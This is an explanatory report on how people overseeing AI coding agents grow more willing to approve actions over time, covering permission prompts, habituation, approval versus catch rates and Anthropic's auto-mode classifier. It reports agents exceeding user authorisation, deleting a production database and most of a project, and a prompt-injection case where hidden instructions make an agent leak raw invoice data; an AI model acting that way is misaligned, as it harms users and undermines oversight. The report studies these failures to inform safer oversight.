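# How human overseers respond when an AI agent's autonomy is increased in steps

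## What an incremental grant is and why a reviewer's answers may change

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending email. A large language model chooses the actions, and other programs, called tools, perform them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of permission systems, uses "agent" in this sense. People who use agents often allow little at first and more later. The person who decides what to allow, called the reviewer or overseer, may answer differently in the sixth week than in the first, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes not.

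The owner of a small online shop might use an agent to maintain its website. At first, the agent only reads the site's files and lists broken links. Next, she lets it correct the pages itself. Later, she lets it run commands to test and publish the site, and eventually buy extra server capacity on the company card.

A *permission prompt* is a request, made while the agent works, for the reviewer to allow or deny one action, such as a purchase of 40 dollars. If she allows it, she approves only that purchase. A *grant* lets the agent take a whole class of actions from then on, such as any server purchase under 200 dollars a month. She can record a grant as a *standing rule*, a setting that determines in advance whether a class of actions is allowed, blocked or needs a prompt. Permissions to read, edit, run commands and spend money form a series of incremental grants, each wider than the last.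 If the series is planned, each level is called a *stage*.

Prompts and rules are both common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. They found approval of individual actions in 15, user-written policies in 14, and configurable boundaries, such as permitted folders, in 16.

Planned stages of autonomy exist mostly as proposals. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) sets separate stages for each skill. The agent starts by observing. It moves up only when there is evidence that it is competent at that skill and a human has authorised the move on record, and it moves down automatically if quality drops. The shop owner could then trust the agent with editing without letting it use the card. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the role that remains for the user. Much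 of the everyday widening of an agent's autonomy follows no such plan and happens as people answer permission prompts.

### How one approval widens

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, includes a sample prompt in which the agent asks to run a project's tests. The reviewer can give four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin the same way; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. In auto mode, a second model, rather than the person, reviews the agent's actions. Two of the three "yes" answers therefore permit more than the one command requested.

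| Form of approval | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Once | The action on the screen | That action only |
| For the session | A class of actions, such as file edits | Until the session ends |
| As a rule | Every command that fits a pattern | Future sessions in the same project, until someone removes the rule |
| As a mode | Most actions, of many kinds | Until someone changes the mode |

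How long an approval lasts is not simply related to how much it permits. In Anthropic's table of tools, file reads need no approval. A "don't ask again" answer for file edits lasts until the session ends, while the same answer for a shell command is permanent for that project and command. The command approval is narrower because it covers one pattern, but it will still apply months later, when the person who gave it may have forgotten it.

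It is also not always obvious how much a rule allows. `git log *` lets the agent view a project's history, while `git *` lets it run every git command. Because `devbox run` starts other programs, a rule for `devbox run *` also allows a command that deletes files. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can display everything the answer would allow, so these surprises should come mainly from rules that people write by hand. A mode can also allow more than its name suggests. According to Anthropic's documentation, acceptEdits also approves deleting and moving files inside the working folder.

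An agent's permissions are harder to narrow than to widen. Wang and colleagues argue that "always allow" answers and session-wide approvals only widen an agent's boundaries, with no principled mechanism for narrowing them. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Commercial agents did better, though unevenly. In mid-2026, Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw a session's access to a folder from within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, although new sessions started without that access. Claude Code does let users delete rules. It also now starts most interactive sessions in auto mode unless a setting overrides that, so new users may never work at the lower levels of autonomy.

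### Four explanations of rising approval

New Claude Code users use full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and more experienced users use it in a larger share, according to the news site The Decoder. Such a rise has at least four possible explanations, which lead to different predictions.

The shop owner may simply have learned that the agent is good at the job. If so, she should approve more often after clean work and less often after a mistake, and she should be not much more willing than before to approve a kind of action the agent has never tried. It should not matter who gave the earlier approvals, so a colleague who reads the same log should reach roughly the same view.

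One proposed reason for the foot-in-the-door effect (greater willingness to grant a large request after a small one) is that people try to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to. If so, the owner, who granted editing herself, would grant commands more readily than a newcomer with the same log. A bad week would also affect her decision less, a pattern psychologists call escalation of commitment.

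Or she may be judging each request against the last one instead of against a fixed limit, so that a budget of 50 dollars looks modest after 40, and 60 after 50. In that case, step size matters most. She should be more likely to approve the same request for 200 dollars after a gradual climb than after a jump from 40, even if she only watched someone else decide the earlier cases. Showing her original limit beside the new request should weaken the effect.

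Habituation is a weaker response to a signal after many exposures, and it can happen even if the requests never get larger. The hundredth prompt to run the same test gets less attention than the third. The sign of habituation is that the reviewer spends less time reading and approves bad requests along with good ones. A break, or a prompt that looks different, should restore some of the attention.

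All four can operate at once, and data from ordinary work rarely separate their effects. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to do so with 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) from AI coding agents. Approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Inline comments fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories declined over the period, which is evidence against reviewers becoming more lenient in general.

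Yu and colleagues favour habituation because, they argue, a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents would keep inspecting as closely as before. This argument is weak, since a reviewer with good evidence that the code is sound has a reason to inspect less, and sound code also leaves less to comment on. They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the period. The typical size of the changes also stayed flat, so the data provide little evidence about what happens when requests grow.

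### What a clean record can justify

Of the four, only learning gives the reviewer a reason to approve more, and simple arithmetic puts a limit on how much a clean record can teach. Suppose each action fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n actions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

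(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. That is about 5% after 60 clean actions and 1% after 300. A bound of one in a thousand requires about 3,000.

This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. A reviewer may also have other evidence, such as test results from the developer. But the record alone supports only this limit, which falls slowly as successful operations accumulate. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for laboratories in which AI systems run experiments, would move a system to a higher level of autonomy after a run without incidents, "typically hundreds of successful operations". Even three hundred successful operations in a row are consistent with a failure rate of one in a hundred. That rate may be tolerable for moving sample plates, but such a record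 is weak support for letting the system handle a hazardous reagent.

A single failure in 300 actions should also make a careful learner more cautious, because it raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 1% to about 1.6%. Bringing the bound back to 1% takes roughly 475 actions in total, with no further failures.

The calculation assumes that the actions are independent, that they share one failure rate, and that somebody would have noticed a failure. All three assumptions are doubtful for agents. Three hundred edits made in one afternoon, on one website and under one set of instructions, may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent trials. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, part of the record belongs to a different agent, whose failure rate may differ. If the agent has copied a password somewhere it should not be, the log may show no sign of it.

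### Why small actions may say little about large ones

Suppose the shop owner's agent has made 300 edits without a mistake, and the next permission she would grant is use of the company card. She has never seen it make a payment. The edits are still some evidence, since an agent that misreads instructions while editing will probably misread them while paying. A bad record on small actions is therefore a strong warning, but a good record is weaker reassurance because payments can go wrong in ways that edits cannot.

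The cost of a failure also changes. Suppose a bad edit costs $5 to repair and a bad payment loses $2,000. At a 1% failure rate, edits lose an average of 5 cents each. Payments would need a failure rate of one in 40,000 to keep the average loss that low, and by the 3/n rule, establishing that rate would take 120,000 payments without a failure. A small shop owner won't collect such a record, so she has to rely on something else, such as a spending cap or reversible payments.

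Software practitioners seem to reason partly in this way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, reports that their permission decisions depend on scope, risk, the task and the environment, and that they care whether they can undo an action. The environment can matter more than the action, and permission to write to a test database may look the same as permission to write to the real one. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues attribute the incident to a configuration that gave a development task write access to live resources.

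Some requests authorise more than they appear to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which seems routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. In other cases, the harm comes from a sequence of actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks for permission to send that report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both approved, and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer who has approved many similar, harmless emails has learned nothing from them about what this attachment contains.

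### Approval rate and catch rate

The *approval rate* is the share of requests that a reviewer approves. The *catch rate* is the share of harmful or unauthorised requests that she refuses. Reports about agents often give the approval rate because any log contains it. Computing the catch rate also requires knowing which requests were harmful or unauthorised.

A reviewer's approval rate doesn't measure how many bad requests she catches. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are bad and she approves 97%. The 30 she refuses could be all the bad ones or all harmless, so her catch rate could be anywhere from 100% to zero. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign of reflexive clicking. It may well be right, but the approval rate alone can't establish that, and Anthropic ran a separate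 experiment to measure the catch rate.

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge requests in one of four interfaces, and deliberately made half the requests unsafe. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action approved 91.7% of the legitimate requests and 55.0% of the unsafe ones, a catch rate of 45%. They approved 73% of requests overall, while a perfect reviewer would have approved 50%. In ordinary use, where far fewer requests are unsafe, a perfect reviewer's approval rate would be much closer to 100%. An approval rate therefore can't be used to measure vigilance without knowing how many requests should have been refused.

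Standing rules also distort the approval rate. Once the shop owner has saved a rule allowing test runs, those requests stop reaching her, and the ones she still sees are unusual. Her approval rate can then fall while the agent's freedom grows.

### The missing experiment

Repeated searches of preprints and the wider web found no experiment that randomly assigns people overseeing an AI agent to grant a large permission either directly or after smaller ones. The nearest studies compare permission rules or levels of autonomy, which leaves open whether it matters how an agent reached a given level. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) took participants through one simulated day with an assistant, using the same 18 actions in every condition, and varied which actions triggered a prompt, ran automatically or were automatically blocked. *Autonomy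 Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) compared an agent that needed approval for every message, one that sent all messages itself, and one that stopped only when it detected possibly sensitive information.

The missing trial would show two groups the same agent, the same log of past work and the same final request, such as access to the company card. One group would already have let the agent read, edit and run commands, while the other would have granted nothing beforehand. A third group would take over from a reviewer who had made the smaller grants, which would help to separate the effect of commitment from that of learning. Filler prompts could equalise the number of interruptions across groups. Some of the final requests would have to be ones that reviewers should refuse, because otherwise the trial would measure only how often people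 say yes.

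## Coding-agent users over hundreds of sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users at different levels of experience. The comparison covers interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, in which the agent never waits for a person to approve an action. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, so some of the rise may come from people discovering the setting and adjusting the product to suit them.

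Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic sees both changes as one shift in how people supervise, from approving each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

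### Why auto-approval and interruptions can rise together

Suppose the shop owner's agent is about to delete a folder of old product photos, and she objects. If the agent asks for approval at each step, her objection counts as a refused prompt. If she has switched to auto-approval, she has to stop the agent after it starts deleting, so the same objection counts as an interruption. Her interruptions would rise after the switch even if she watched no more closely than before. Turns that don't pause for approval can also include more work, which gives her more to object to.

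A rough calculation shows how different the two ways of working would have to be for the switch to explain the whole rise. Let m be the interruption rate under manual approval and a the rate under auto-approval, and suppose that neither changes with experience. If auto-approval covers 20% of turns among new users and 40% among experienced ones, then:

0.8m + 0.2a = 5%

0.6m + 0.4a = 9%

The solution is m = 1% and a = 21%, so people would have to interrupt about twenty times as often under auto-approval as under manual approval. This calculation treats shares of sessions as shares of turns, which is only roughly right. The gap is so large that something else probably contributed. Anthropic suggests one possible factor: experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input.

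Most interruptions also have little to do with danger. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In another 7%, users wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the work. Anthropic reasonably takes the higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring. But a user who closely monitors the quality of the work can still miss the agent copying a password, so the interruption rate doesn't show how often users catch dangerous actions.

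Stepping in also works only if the damage is slow or can be undone. The shop owner can undo a bad edit after she notices it, but she can't take back an email to a customer. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, so stepping in late may be good enough for most agent work. In the same data, Claude detected human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Anthropic found that Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there.

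### Whether the same people changed

The auto-approval figures compare whoever was using Claude Code at each session count. Even the earliest eligible users had signed up only 152 days before Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so they had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. The most experienced users are therefore unusually heavy users, and they may have preferred auto-approval from the start.

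The share of auto-approved sessions can rise with experience even if no user changes their habits, because users who approve actions manually may quit at a higher rate. If 200 of 1,000 new users auto-approve every session and 800 never do, auto-approval starts at 20%. If 60 of the first group and 90 of the second are still using the product by session 750, it now covers 60 of 150 sessions, or 40%. Such uneven dropout is plausible, since people who keep the prompts on and find them tiresome have a reason to quit. Anthropic says that people grant the agent more autonomy as they gain experience. That may well be true of many users, but showing it would require following the same people from their early sessions to their late ones.

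Better models are another possible cause, since newer ones were available by the time of each user's later sessions. Anthropic has some evidence that better models aren't the only cause, but it concerns the length of turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no sharp jumps when new models came out. This is weak evidence about auto-approval, because it describes one turn in a thousand, and the median stayed at around 45 seconds. People may also take weeks to notice that a new model is better, which would smooth out any jump.

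Anthropic's figures for its own staff fit the learning explanation better. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and employees of the company that makes the agent are not typical users. Part of the improvement may also have come from employees learning to write better instructions.

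### How much users had allowed in their settings

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that, as of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had saved at least one standing rule that allowed shell commands. Of these rules, 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python. A rule allowing Python is almost as permissive as one allowing every command, because Python will run any code the agent gives it.

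The wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone with a rule had one that allowed almost anything. If they are shares of those with a rule, about half did.

A larger group, 62% of users, had either used bypass mode, which turns permission prompts off, or answered "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure includes anyone who did so even once, so it is weak evidence of how people work now. Bypass mode was on at the start of 25% of interactive sessions, which is a better guide to current behaviour, although heavy users count for more in that figure. The share of users with a saved shell rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Because saved rules persist, this share can grow even if people become no more willing to save them.

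The learning explanation doesn't account well for how broad the rules are. A clean record of test runs gives the shop owner little reason to allow every Python program or turn off all prompts. Someone who was only learning from the agent's record would start with narrow rules and widen them as evidence came in. The large number of broad rules suggests that convenience plays a large part.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. A developer may run the agent on a disposable machine with no valuable data, where a broad permission rule carries little risk. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic's settings figures don't separate disposable machines from those that hold sensitive data, such as company passwords.

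### Refusing a plan and refusing a prompt

Claude Code sometimes asks the user to approve a plan of the work it intends to do. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. That may be right, but the two rates are not directly comparable.

A plan covers a whole task, and there is often something in it that the user would do differently. Rejecting it costs little because the work has not begun, and may simply be a way to ask for another version. Most prompts, by contrast, concern routine commands that deserve approval. A user also sees many prompts in the course of a task. If each prompt had an independent 3% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal in a task with 16 prompts would be:

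1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

So people could object to something in 39% of tasks under either arrangement. To show that people review plans more carefully, a study would have to plant the same fault in a plan and in a prompt and compare how often people catch it in each.

Anthropic's approval figures also don't reliably show a trend. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives an approval rate of 93% for permission prompts, and the August figure is 97%. If the two were comparable, refusals would have more than halved in five months. Anthropic doesn't say which users or dates either figure covers, or whether it counted prompts the same way both times. The prompts may also have changed, because automated checking and standing rules both affect which requests reach a person. *Auto mode for Claude Code* had introduced automated checking as a research preview in March, and users were adding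 standing rules throughout the period.

### The reasons users give

Usage logs record what people approved but not why. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The researchers think this is probably an underestimate because the answers were self-reported. A similar share, 31.8%, said they paid less attention once the agent had performed reliably several times.

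The first answer could describe habituation, and the second sounds like learning. One interviewee gave both answers, having watched the agent less after it had done well several times and also noticed that the permission requests were all much alike: "So after that, I stopped caring." If both causes can affect one person, the rise in auto-approval across thousands of users probably has more than one cause too.

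Other interviewees described pressures unrelated to the agent's record. One had almost given up reviewing when work was due in three hours. Experience did not always make people more lenient, though. Another interviewee found it exhausting to read every request carefully, but had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

About three quarters of respondents (76.6%) also said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others, and 56.1% said they would never grant root access, which gives full control of a computer. If they behave as they say, much of the decline in their care may be on requests that need little of it. But the respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and the researchers did not watch them work. Respondents may well remember deletions they considered carefully better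 than ones they approved in a hurry.

The study warns designers that repeatedly clicking "allow" should not, by itself, count as evidence that a user wants the system to decide the same way in future. Some proposed permission systems use a person's past decisions to predict future ones. If the shop owner approves 30 server changes during a rushed week before a sale, such a system might start approving them for her, even though she only wanted to finish on time and never chose to give standing permission.

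### How prompts lead people to "always allow"

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of cases in which AI agents damaged or leaked files or could have done so. The reports cover 13 agent products. Confirmed harm appears in 158 of them, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. The researchers judged that the way users reviewed actions contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information to judge the request. A few reports fall into both groups. The researchers conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to always allow requests.

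In one of their examples, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace a single word in a file. The permission prompt displays a dense shell script that checks whether the file exists, makes the change and searches for the result. It also offers to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A user who can't easily follow such scripts gains little by reading them. Choosing "Don't ask again" saves them the trouble, but it also approves later `sed -i` edits that may have nothing to do with this file.

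The same can happen with a sandbox, a restricted area in which an agent's commands run. When a legitimate command fails in the sandbox, some products ask the user for permission to rerun it outside. After enough of these requests, users may turn the sandbox off.

Users sometimes grant broad permissions to meet a real need rather than out of fatigue. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user's mistake was to grant a wider permission than the clean-up required.

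These reports can't show how often auto-approval leads to damage, because nobody files a report about a session where nothing went wrong. The 80 auto-approved cases make up 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode. The two figures cover different products and periods, so the match means little, but the count of 80 alone is not evidence of extra risk. The reports are more useful for learning how people come to switch protections off, though the researchers often had to infer the motive from a short public complaint.

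### Automated checking becomes the default

In August 2026, Anthropic began to stop requiring users to give most of these approvals. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set another default. Later versions of Claude Code extended the default beyond those plans, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would adopt the same default the following week for new sessions on those three plans.

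In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. A classifier, the second model that takes the reviewer's place, checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent is supposed to find a safer way to do the task, or it may ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. While auto mode is on, Claude Code also suspends very broad standing rules, such as those for Python, because they would let commands skip the classifier. Auto mode therefore gives the agent more freedom than step-by-step approval, but less than many users had already given it.

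Anthropic bases its case for the change partly on an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But people chose which mode to use, and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so the gap could be larger or smaller in ordinary use.

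In tests that Anthropic reported in March, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, sometimes because the user had earlier approved a similar action. Replacing the human reviewer with a classifier therefore doesn't remove the risk that permission for a small action is taken as permission for a larger one.

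By August, the classifier was blocking 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester experiment. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this leaves 11% unblocked. He accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

Users can still choose the mode, name the services the classifier should trust, and specify actions it must never allow. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live production infrastructure themselves. But because many people will keep the default, in a repeat of the February study a high rate of automatic approval could no longer be treated as the users' choice.

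The requests that still reach a person are also more likely to be harmful. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 actions are harmful. At the error rates Anthropic measured in March, the classifier would block 83 of them, along with about 400 (0.4%) of the harmless actions. About one in six blocked actions would then be harmful, compared with one in a thousand overall. If the agent asks the user to approve a blocked action, a habit of approving 97% of requests is much more dangerous than it was with routine prompts.

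## Testers shown one dangerous command among routine ones

Usage logs don't record which permission prompts deserved a refusal, but in an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, the organisers knew which ones did. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, in which they worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

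The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%, with a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points). Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including all but six of those the testers refused.

Anthropic doesn't report how often these testers refused harmless requests, which makes their catch rate harder to interpret. If they refused about 3% of routine prompts, as ordinary users do, they were four or five times as likely to refuse the dangerous one, so at least some of them were reading the prompts. That difference nearly disappears in long sessions. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

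### Why most testers approved it even early on

The fall in the refusal rate from 17% to 5% is the experiment's most direct evidence on repeated approvals, but it accounts for few of the misses. If all 1,053 testers had refused at the early rate of 17%, there would have been about 179 refusals instead of 143. By that estimate, the decline explains 36 of the 910 approvals, or 4%.

Some testers may not have recognised the danger. The article calls them "professional testers", while the caption on Anthropic's chart calls them "developers", so it isn't clear how many could easily read a shell command. But people who are looking for dangerous commands can find many of them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over 409,000 decisions, the average player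 caught about two thirds of the threats. Players knew that threats were coming, and about 34% of the commands were threats. Some also did well by refusing nearly everything. While 35.2% caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. The comparison with Anthropic's testers is loose, because the players were volunteers and saw different commands, but the gap between two thirds and 13.6% is wide enough to suggest that many of the testers weren't looking for dangerous commands.

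The testers had little reason to check the commands closely. A tester in a practice environment would lose nothing by approving a command that wipes a site, whereas the shop owner would lose hers. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI tools, participants said they adjusted their scrutiny to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Under time pressure, they put finishing the task first. Paid work on somebody else's code has low stakes and is probably less interesting, so 13.6% may well understate how well people protect their own projects. Knowing they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful, but nobody had told them what the evaluation was about, so they may have put the extra effort into the code.

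Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the figures in an article justifying its decision to make auto mode the default, and months earlier it had given approval fatigue as a reason for building auto mode. An outside vendor recorded the responses, which is some protection against bias. But the article doesn't include the commands, the session lengths or the number of testers behind the 17% and the 5%, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment closely.

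### Tiredness, haste and differences between testers

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the number of prompts before the dangerous one.

Without that, differences in testers' speed could produce the decline on their own. Suppose every session lasts an hour. A tester who spends five seconds on each prompt will get through far more than one who spends thirty, so the testers who reach a fiftieth prompt will mostly be the fast ones. They might have missed the dangerous command even if it had appeared at the third prompt.

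How lopsided would the groups have to be? Say that careful testers always refuse 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones always refuse 2%, and let c be the share of careful testers in a group:

0.20c + 0.02(1 − c) = 0.17 gives c ≈ 0.83

0.20c + 0.02(1 − c) = 0.05 gives c ≈ 0.17

So five-sixths of the early group would have to be careful testers, but only one-sixth of the late group. Assuming different catch rates for the two types changes these shares, but the careful share always has to fall by at least 70%. A shift that large is conceivable if testers' prompt counts depended heavily on their speed, but I have no basis for guessing whether it happened. Placing the dangerous prompt at a random position, in sessions long enough for slow testers to reach it, would settle the question.

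Chance is a less likely explanation. Even if the late group had only 100 testers, a 5% catch rate would mean five refusals, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 11%, still well below 17%.

Tiredness is harder to rule out because it increases over a session, as does the number of prompts a tester has seen. Unlike habituation, which reduces attention to whatever keeps repeating, tiredness reduces attention to everything, including the code. In the browser game, players' miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end, which, according to scalex.dev, could be due to fatigue or to the clock running out.

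### How habituation to warnings develops

Research on computer security warnings has separated these causes further. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues describe how habituation develops. A person who sees a warning for the first time forms a mental model of it. When another warning appears, the brain unconsciously compares it with the model. If the two are similar, the person looks at the new warning less and relies on the remembered one, but if they differ, the person pays attention again. Repetition makes the model more stable, and time away from the warnings lets it fade.

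Permission prompts fit this account well. The box, buttons and layout stay the same and only the command changes, so the dangerous command appears in a format the reviewer has already learned to skim.

People start to habituate to warnings quickly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning, and fell further after that. If permission prompts work the same way, Anthropic's early group had already habituated to some extent, and testers who use coding agents at work may have been habituated before the test began.

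To follow the process for longer, Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Each day, they showed the participants 260 images for three seconds each. Twenty warnings appeared four times in a fixed form, and another twenty appeared four times with a different look each time: a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The rest were ordinary software screens, including 20 new ones each day. The new screens were a check for tiredness, since a tired person should respond less to new images as well as to old ones.

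*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) reports a five-day experiment on how people's attention to warnings changes with repetition. Participants' gaze came to rest on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Within a day, the average fell by about 0.31 with each repeat of a fixed warning and by about 0.20 with each repeat of a varied one. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the week's decline. The experiment had only fifteen participants, and they saw 260 images a day, far more than anyone meets in ordinary life. The paper concludes that single-session studies are a reasonable guide to what happens across a working week, which makes it easier to compare such studies with Anthropic's single sessions.

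Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment to test whether people who look less at a warning also obey it less. For three weeks, 102 students used their own Android phones to download and rank three apps every weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed what the app wanted permission to do. The researchers told the students to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had passed a quiz on this list, and they could lose course credit for reviewing too many such apps. About a third of the warnings contained a forbidden permission.

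The researchers randomly assigned each student a warning that always looked the same or one whose appearance kept changing. At first, both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the group with the fixed warning rejected 55%, and the group with the changing warning rejected 76%.

The effect of any one warning was tiny. The researchers' model works in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of rejecting a risky app. For a fixed warning, it starts at 2.08, which corresponds to 89%, and falls by 0.027 with each warning seen. The students saw 4.74 warnings a day, or about 71 over the 15 days. Leaving aside the effect of breaks:

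2.08 − 71 × 0.027 ≈ 0.16

That corresponds to a rejection rate of 54%, close to the students' actual rate. A student would hardly notice the change from one warning to the next.

This experiment is better evidence of habituation than Anthropic's because the students were assigned to groups at random. They may have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app, or grown bored with the study, but both would affect the two groups alike, so the 21-point gap at the end must come from the look of the warning. The groups started level, so the varied warnings were not simply more alarming. The 11-point fall that remained with varied warnings, from 87% to 76%, could be due to learning or boredom as easily as habituation.

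Two older experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, summarised by Vance and colleagues, come closest to Anthropic's swapped prompt. In the first, people clicked through a rapid series of identical dialog boxes until the message changed, and only 14% noticed the change at once. The second compared four frequencies of exposure and found that showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed immediately to about a third. Anthropic's figures are similar, at 13.6% overall with a fall from 17% to 5%. The tasks were too different for the match itself to mean much, but the second experiment deliberately varied the amount of repetition, which makes repetition a more plausible cause of the decline among Anthropic's testers.

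### People miss what they rarely see

Reviewers who see many harmless prompts also learn that danger is rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that rarity alone makes people worse at finding things, which is a concern when they screen luggage for knives or mammograms for tumours. According to Kunar, Rich and Wolfe, people in such experiments can miss 30–40% of targets that appear in only 1–2% of trials. Kunar and colleagues list three proposed causes: people stop searching too soon, demand more evidence before they report a target, or press the usual button by mistake.

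The effect has held up in much larger samples. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage, and found very poor detection of the rarest items. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that the data covered about 200 million trials, and quotes the researcher Stephen Mitroff saying his team has since replicated the effect several times. Mitroff also points out that cancer may be present in 1% of mammogram cases, while any particular sign of it is ten times rarer. Similarly, a person reviewing an agent's requests may occasionally see a harmful one, but almost never one of a given kind.

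The tendency to miss rare targets is also hard to counteract. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing searchers down and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection was adding occasional bursts of trials with many targets and feedback on each answer, which also produced more false alarms.

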